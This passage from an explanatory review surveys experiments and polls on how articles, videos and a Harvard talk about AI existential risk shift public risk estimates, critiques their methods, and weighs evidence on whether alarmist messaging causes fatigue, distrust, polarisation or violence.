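The measured changes range from about 1 to 11 percentage points, and the largest come from studies without a control group. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes one of the better-designed experiments, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. It randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read a fearful article about catastrophic AI risk, one read a hopeful article, one read a mixed article, and the control group read none of them.

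The fearful article did the most to raise both perceptions of risk and support for a six-month pause in some AI development. After reading it, 9% of people rated the existential risk as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. The differences between them weren't statistically significant, although the forum's automatic summary says that the hopeful article created greater support for regulation.

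Johanna used only one article for each tone, so something other than emotion could explain the differences. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear. Johanna urged caution about the results because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

#### What happens when people hear the other side?

AI Impacts asked people for their probability of doom, showed them one short argument and then asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 points.

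An earlier round listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that a balanced explainer could leave viewers less worried than before. That wouldn't make it a bad explainer, since people may have learned about objections they hadn't considered.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Participants were told that experts saw a substantial chance of extinction, "e.g. 5%". The median participant had started at 11%, so one reader suggested that people were moving towards the experts' lower figure. If so, an accurate report of the researchers' survey might calm some people, even though its makers intended it as a warning.

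#### Before-and-after surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, ran an early test of how real news articles and videos affect beliefs about AI. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults immediately before and after each saw one item, with 50 people per item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos produced larger increases than articles, but the speakers and arguments also differed, so the format may not be the reason.

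In April 2023, the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the average estimate rose by about 11 points after an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in TIME, and by about 4 after another TIME article and one from Fox News. Before seeing anything, 12.3% of participants named AI among three possible causes of extinction, compared with 6.9% in the first study. The group describes this as 178% growth, but the increase was 78%, because the new figure is 1.78 times the old one.

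A more recent survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), compares what an audience believed before and after a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, the moderator, questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised several objections, including the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

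About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but it is less informative here. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40-60% and 60-80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median could jump 20 points if just a few people moved up one range.

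People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates the most, by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. These groups are small, but the pattern matters for YouTube because its recommender system tends to show AI risk videos to people who have watched similar ones, and they may change their minds less than newcomers would.

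#### How far can we trust these results?

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Control group | Change in perceived existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in three experiments | Five headlines with introductions | Yes | 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Johanna | 1,200 | One article | Yes | "Extremely high" chosen by 9% after the fearful article, compared with 2% |
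| AI Impacts, main poll | 500 | One short argument | An argument about music | About 1.3 percentage points |
| Georgiadis | 500 | One article or video | No | 6.8 points |
| *AI x-risk in the news* | 350 | One article or video | No | About 4 to 11 points |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | A talk and discussion of about an hour | No | 6 points |

Some people change their answer just because they are asked twice. AI Impacts found that estimates moved more in both directions when people used a slider, probably because they couldn't find the same spot again. It also gave some participants an argument that AI threatens humanity because it might contribute a lot to music production, and they found this more compelling than most of the real arguments. Without a comparison like this, researchers can't separate the effect of a warning from noise or from participants' guesses about what the researchers want.

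The Harvard audience also chose to attend. Its members started with a median estimate of 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although the Harvard question asked them to assume that nobody would seriously restrict AI companies. People who choose to attend a talk with an alarming title may respond differently from people who come across a video by accident. The paid participants in the other studies, by contrast, had to read or watch things that many of them would otherwise have scrolled past.

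In most of these studies, people answered within minutes of seeing the material. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. At that rate, her 6.8-point effect would shrink to 3.4 points, but nobody surveyed the participants again to check. Several researchers also had a stake in the results. The Existential Risk Observatory wants to raise awareness, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Their published methods allow readers to see these problems, but studies by outside researchers would be more convincing.

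Two searches found no randomised test of a real AI risk video, though one may exist. Researchers could run a good test by showing half the participants the SciShow episode about AI and the other half an unrelated SciShow episode, then asking both groups about AI a month later. If people's estimates typically varied by 25 points, the researchers would need about 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference, and about 5,800 per group for a 1.3-point difference. The Observatory's groups of 50 were therefore far too small to show which videos worked best.

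### Does alarmist content cause fatigue, distrust, polarisation or violence?

There is little direct evidence for any of these harms. Most researchers measured reactions to a single warning and didn't compare alarmist content with alarming but accurate content.

Fatigue is plausible because people dislike thinking about death. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. In Johanna's study, people who had read the fearful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk about the risks. But they read only one article, and people who see a new prediction of doom every day might react very differently. Finding out would take an experiment lasting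 weeks or months.

The lower credibility of Johanna's fearful article suggests that frightening people can make them trust a communicator somewhat less. Many people also distrust AI companies. In Seismic's survey, 42% thought developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. To call this distrust a harm of alarmist content, we would have to show that such content caused it and that the companies deserve more trust than they get. Repeated false alarms could also make people ignore a later, correct warning, so campaigners have good reason to be accurate.

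#### Are people splitting into camps?

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is developing too fast varies between polls. It was 22 points in AP-NORC's September survey, with Democrats more likely to say so, and 5 points in YouGov's poll from late May and early June. Attitudes may have changed over the summer, when Donald Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown, but differences between the polls could also explain much of the change. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that human control of AI should be a priority.

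A simple left-right divide is even less evident outside the United States. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. Perceptions of risk affected these choices but left-right ideology didn't, so content that changes how dangerous AI seems could influence the rules people want without dividing them by party.

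AI experts seem to be forming camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes online debate as increasingly tribal, with insults such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that some saw AI as a controllable tool, while others expected it to become an agent that people couldn't control. Yet over three quarters of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried experts knew the fewest safety concepts. Learning about the arguments may have worried the others, or they may have read more because they were already worried.

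#### Can warnings lead to violence?

OpenAI has blamed "doomer" rhetoric for an attack on the home of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Many of the people the company blames want to regulate it. The timing of a warning isn't enough to show that it caused the attack. Better evidence would be the attacker's own messages, a record of what he or she had been reading and watching, and some sign that this content affected the decision to attack. Even then, an angry person might have found another justification without it.

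The experiments can't rule out such an effect either. Suppose a warning reaches 100 million people and raises each person's chance of committing an attack by one in 100 million. We would expect one additional attack, but an experiment with 10,000 participants would almost certainly detect nothing. Surveys of ordinary readers are a poor way to study violence because the people who commit it are few and very unusual.

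The actions that content calls for also matter. One video might explain why AI might be dangerous and ask viewers to write to their representatives, while another calls a named executive a murderer who must be stopped by any means. Both could frighten the same viewer, but only the second suggests responding with violence. An attack wouldn't show that the first video was wrong about AI, because people can respond terribly to an accurate warning.
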